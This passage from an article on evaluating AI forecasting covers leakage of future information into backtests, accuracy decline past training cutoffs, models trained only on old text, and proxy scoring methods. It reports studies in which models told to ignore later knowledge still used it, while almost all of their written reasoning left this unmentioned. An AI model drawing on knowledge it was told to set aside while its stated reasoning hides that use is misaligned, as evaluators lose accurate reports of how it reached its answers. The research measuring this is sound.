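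Official statistics can also leak future information if a backtest uses them before their publication date. Guan and Chen (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting*, replaced each month's unpublished inflation figure with an estimate available at the time. They had a small language model rank seven types of US share by expected return over 36 months. The median rank correlation between its rankings and the outcomes was 0.15, against 0.16 for a rule that averaged the outcomes following the four most similar past months. The language model's mean correlation was higher, 0.13 against 0.07, but its confidence interval included zero.

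### Leaks through training data

An evaluator might try telling a model to ignore outcomes that are in its training data. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models still did much better on questions that had resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data cover elections and wars so heavily.

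Reading the models' written reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Almost 99% of the reasoning from models trained to reason step by step didn't mention later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others.

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the team compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two had similar scores on questions that were new to both.

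#### What a model recalls about the economy

*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, measured this kind of memory by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past values of US economic statistics, without a search tool. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation. It was much less accurate on the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), with a typical error of about one point.

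Agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and revise it later. The model's answers blended the two versions even when the researchers asked for only one. When they asked for the first estimate, the best-fitting blend gave it a weight of 66% and gave 34% to the revised figure, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

The study also tested whether the next quarter's growth affected the model's answer for the current quarter, although the instructions prohibited using later information. It measured new information as the gap between the next quarter's growth and what professional forecasters had expected. With controls for recent growth and for those expectations, higher unexpected growth in the next quarter was associated with a higher answer for the current quarter. The relationship was not significant without the controls, so Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.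 In a backtest, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as the professionals', and often somewhat better, but these leaks make that result hard to trust.

#### Fake dates

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) developed a test that doesn't depend on professional forecasts. They gave a model real figures for US interest rates, growth and inflation from May 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, repeated runs should give the same spread of forecasts with either date. If the spreads differ, the model may be drawing on what it knows about 2006.

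None of the three open models passed the test. For example, the forecasts differed clearly for November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis.

A model could fail this test without a leak if it responds to the date for another reason, such as associating 2030 with science fiction. Eliseev and Seleznev partly addressed this by varying the date only among years after the models' training data ended, and found much smaller differences. A model could also pass despite a leak, if the same later information affects both forecasts.

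#### How much a leak improves the score

Even a partial leak can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times as large, so the Brier score falls by a share of

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose a model would forecast 40% without leaked information, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

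Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents included the answers to forecasting questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by 0.011 in Bench to the Future 2, so a small leak could change a ranking.

Evaluators usually look for leaks by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can suggest a leak where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older of these questions. A model's training data are more informative about the world shortly after its cutoff than about the world a year later, which produces the same pattern as a leak.

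A sudden drop at the cutoff is better evidence of a leak, because knowledge that doesn't include the outcomes should fade gradually. The researchers found such a drop for GPT-5.5, whose advantage over older models' real-time forecasts fell by 0.078 at its cutoff in December 2025 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), though one side of that comparison had only 60 questions. They found no significant drop for three other models at their own cutoffs, but the tests could easily have missed a drop smaller than about 0.05. The method also measures the leak only near the cutoff. Correcting for leaked outcomes from five years earlier would require a further assumption about how accuracy without a leak changes over that time.

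These problems explain why Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on backtests. One AI system scored 0.093 on 177 past questions, against 0.095 for the human crowd. It was ahead only after a statistical correction that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts, and an informal retest on other questions failed to reproduce the result. Another system scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results, and their live test had only 64 questions. Metaculus still considers backtests useful for developing bots if the model's training data end before the questions do. Some developers who use them have done well in live tournaments.

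Newer benchmarks are designed to enforce the boundary automatically. *OracleProto* (2026) selects questions based on each model's cutoff and checks search results for later information. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes, for each model, any question that starts before that model's cutoff. Without that filter, models with recent training data looked considerably better than they were.

### Accuracy as the knowledge gap grows

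The gradual fading that complicates leak detection can also look like an effect of the horizon in a skill curve. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured this fading with Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates questions from each day's news. They tested models on 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. The table shows accuracy without search on the four-option multiple-choice questions, where random guessing gets 25%.

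| Model | Training data end | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |

The performance of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls most steeply around each model's own training cutoff. Comparing them on questions from the same year removes any change in difficulty that affects both equally. Claude's lead grew from 8 percentage points in 2022 to 13 in 2023, a year mostly after GPT-4's cutoff but covered by Claude's training data. The lead shrank to 10 points in 2024, which was mostly after both cutoffs, so part of the 2023 lead must come from memory rather than forecasting.

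Dai and colleagues found that giving models news articles from closer to the event improved accuracy, but accuracy still declined over the years. For most models, it declined even with the article that contained the answer. The team attributes the decline to outdated training. Changes in the questions could also explain it, especially because the team switched the models that wrote them in autumn 2024.

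GPT-3.5's row is the closest thing here to a multi-year skill curve. Its training data ends in September 2021, so without search it is in effect forecasting about one year ahead for 2022, two for 2023 and three for 2024. Its accuracy hardly changed over that range, but some of that accuracy probably came from the wording of the questions. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use patterns in the wording to get more than 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions right. Such clues work equally well at any horizon, so they would keep the curve flat even if the model had no foresight.

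Newer models show a similar decline on better questions. In Zhang and Stadie's test, four of the five models did better on older questions, and their scores worsened relative to the human crowd's by 0.044 to 0.061 from the earlier half of their test periods to the later half. All those questions came from forecasting platforms, and none had resolved before the models' cutoffs. However, the differences shrank sharply when Zhang and Stadie compared all five models over one common period, so some of the decline may reflect which questions fell in which months.

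Outdated knowledge may not be the main limit on forecasting skill, at least in science. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave models relevant research from before their cutoffs. This improved their predictions of later scientific events but left a large shortfall. When GPT-5.4 predicted the timing of events, the remaining shortfall was more than six times as large as the part due to missing knowledge.

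Measuring the knowledge gap requires knowing when a model's training data end, but published dates differ. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) puts the cutoff of Claude Opus 4.7 in early 2025, while Liptay and colleagues give January 2026. For an event in September 2026, the knowledge gap is about 20 months by the first date and eight by the second. Even a correct date can understate the gap, because a model's knowledge declines before its cutoff. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on most economic statistics roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff, possibly because fewer books and articles had been written about those months.

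### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also avoid leaks by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. The talk *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes using such models to test forecasting methods. For example, a model trained on text up to 2019 could forecast the course of the pandemic as it received new evidence, and the evaluator could score it immediately.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained small models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models with monthly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Their models came close to ordinary open models of similar size on tests of language and common sense.

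With these monthly versions, an evaluator could build a skill curve over ten years as follows.

1. Take the version from January 2013 and ask it a fixed set of questions, such as whether unemployment in each of 40 countries will be higher after one, two, five and ten years.
2. Repeat this with each later version.
3. Score every forecast on its target date, and compute the base rate and persistence forecasts from data available when the forecast was made.
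4. Compare the horizons within each version before averaging across versions.

The last step matters because only versions from 2016 or earlier can have ten-year outcomes by now, but all can have one-year outcomes. If later versions are better models, averaging all versions would make short horizons look easier than they are. The models built by He and colleagues did improve markedly once better web data became available for 2013 onwards.

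An evaluator could use the same models to separate the effect of the horizon from that of the knowledge gap. For an outcome in January 2020, the evaluator could give saved news from January 2019 to both the January 2019 version and the January 2017 version. Both would forecast one year ahead, but the knowledge gap would be one year for the first and three years for the second. Any difference in accuracy beyond ordinary variation between versions would come from the older training data.

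Even so, 2013 to 2026 is too short to contain two ten-year periods that don't overlap, so hundreds of ten-year questions would all span the same pandemic and the same rise in inflation.

#### What these models have measured so far

The economic tests of these models have covered much shorter horizons. In one, He and colleagues used news to predict the next day's share returns. Portfolios based on their models did about as well as those based on Llama 3.1, a much larger model with later training data, which suggests that leaks matter little for that task. Kelly and colleagues also tested portfolios, with similar results. In both studies, the language model only turns text into numbers, which a separate statistical method uses to make predictions. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the model could assign a sensible probability to an election result five years ahead.

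The test with the longest range used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text ends in 1930. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its developers gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the text was under the model. The improbability rose sharply for events after 1930, peaked for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

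That curve covers decades, but it doesn't measure forecasting skill. Talkie gives a sentence about a television broadcast a low probability partly because the words are unfamiliar. A fairer test would pair each real event with a similar one that didn't happen, such as the actual winner of an election and the runner-up, and check whether Talkie gave the real one a higher probability. The test would also need a simple baseline. Because all of Talkie's forecasts start in 1930, a horizon of 30 years always means 1960, so the evaluator can't separate the effect of the horizon from the peculiarities of that decade.

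Talkie's training text also contains some later information, including material about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Such information can enter through new prefaces to old books. The developers used a modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers during later training, which can also introduce modern ideas. People tend to preserve texts that later turned out to matter, so even correctly dated text can hint at the future.

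#### Small models and flat curves

These results are hard to apply to current AI mainly because the models tested are weak. If a 4-billion-parameter model does no better than the base rate at five years, the reason may be the horizon or the model. A weak model's curve can also be misleadingly flat because the model has little skill to lose. In Daily Oracle, the small model Gemma-2-2B had the mildest decline in accuracy on yes-or-no questions, from 59% in 2020 to 56% in 2024, but it was never far above the 50% expected from guessing.

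Testing models of several sizes would help. If doubling a model's size raised its skill by a similar amount at one-year and five-year horizons, the shape of the curve might carry over to larger models. If it raised skill only at one year, larger models would have steeper curves. A full-sized model would give stronger evidence, but according to the talk on vintage models, training one would cost more than $200 million and take perhaps 50 trillion words of text. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Its developers estimate they could collect more than a trillion, enough to train a model at the level of GPT-3.5.

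### Scoring forecasts before the outcome

For current models and distant events, the only immediate option is a proxy score, which grades a forecast without its outcome.

#### Agreement with skilled forecasters

The simplest proxy is the squared distance between a model's forecast and the median forecast of a skilled group. It works if the group is much more accurate than the model. But suppose the true chance of an event is 40% and the group's median is 20%. A model that matches the group gets a perfect score of 0, while a model that correctly forecasts 40% gets a worse score of 0.04. This measure therefore can't show that a forecaster is better than the group, which is a serious limitation now that AI has likely caught up with superforecasters at short horizons.

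Metaculus has seen this proxy fail. It used software to search for a prompt that would bring GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the site's human community forecasts. The new prompt did better than the original on that measure, but on about 350 live questions in autumn 2025 it averaged 2.8 points per question, against 4.7 for the original. This is only one prompt and one season, and out-of-date community forecasts may have contributed. Still, the proxy favored the worse of two prompts, so it isn't a safe guide to choosing between models.

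#### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another skilled group, whose members are predicting the median of the first. Neither group sees the other's answers. If everyone expects the other group to reason carefully, the best strategy is to work out the most defensible probability and report it. This gives people a reason to make an effort on questions about 2050 or 2100 that they might never see resolved.

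Reciprocal scoring rewards accuracy only to the extent that the groups being predicted are accurate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both superforecasters and domain experts thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A forecaster who expected a gold medal would have had to report a low probability to get a good reciprocal score. AI did reach that level by 2025, so the score would have penalised the better forecast. A language model might also predict the group's opinion by recalling what such people usually write, without estimating the event's probability.

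#### Logical consistency

Consistency checks don't need a human reference. The probability that an event happens by 2035 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2030, and the probabilities that it will and won't happen must add up to 100%. When they don't, the evaluator can calculate the minimum avoidable error. If a model's two answers add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each makes them consistent and improves the average Brier score by e²/4, whatever the outcome. For example, a model that says 60% to "Will this treaty still be in force in 2035?" and 60% to the opposite question has e = 0.2. Its average Brier score will be 0.01 worse than if it had said 50% to both, about the same as the difference between the best two individual agents in Bench to the Future 2.

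The check can't detect errors that are consistent with each other. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the test of opposites perfectly, and one who compounds a wrong yearly risk over ten years passes the test of deadlines. Optimising a model for consistency alone could make its forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate.

There is some evidence that consistent forecasters are also more accurate. In Tetlock's nuclear forecasts, the proliferation specialists came closest to the compounding formula and also had the best scores after 25 years, though that is a single comparison between two small groups. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and others, 2024) reported that language models with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. Paleka, Sudhir and others also published a set of questions that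 resolve by 2028, which will allow the same test at a horizon of several years.
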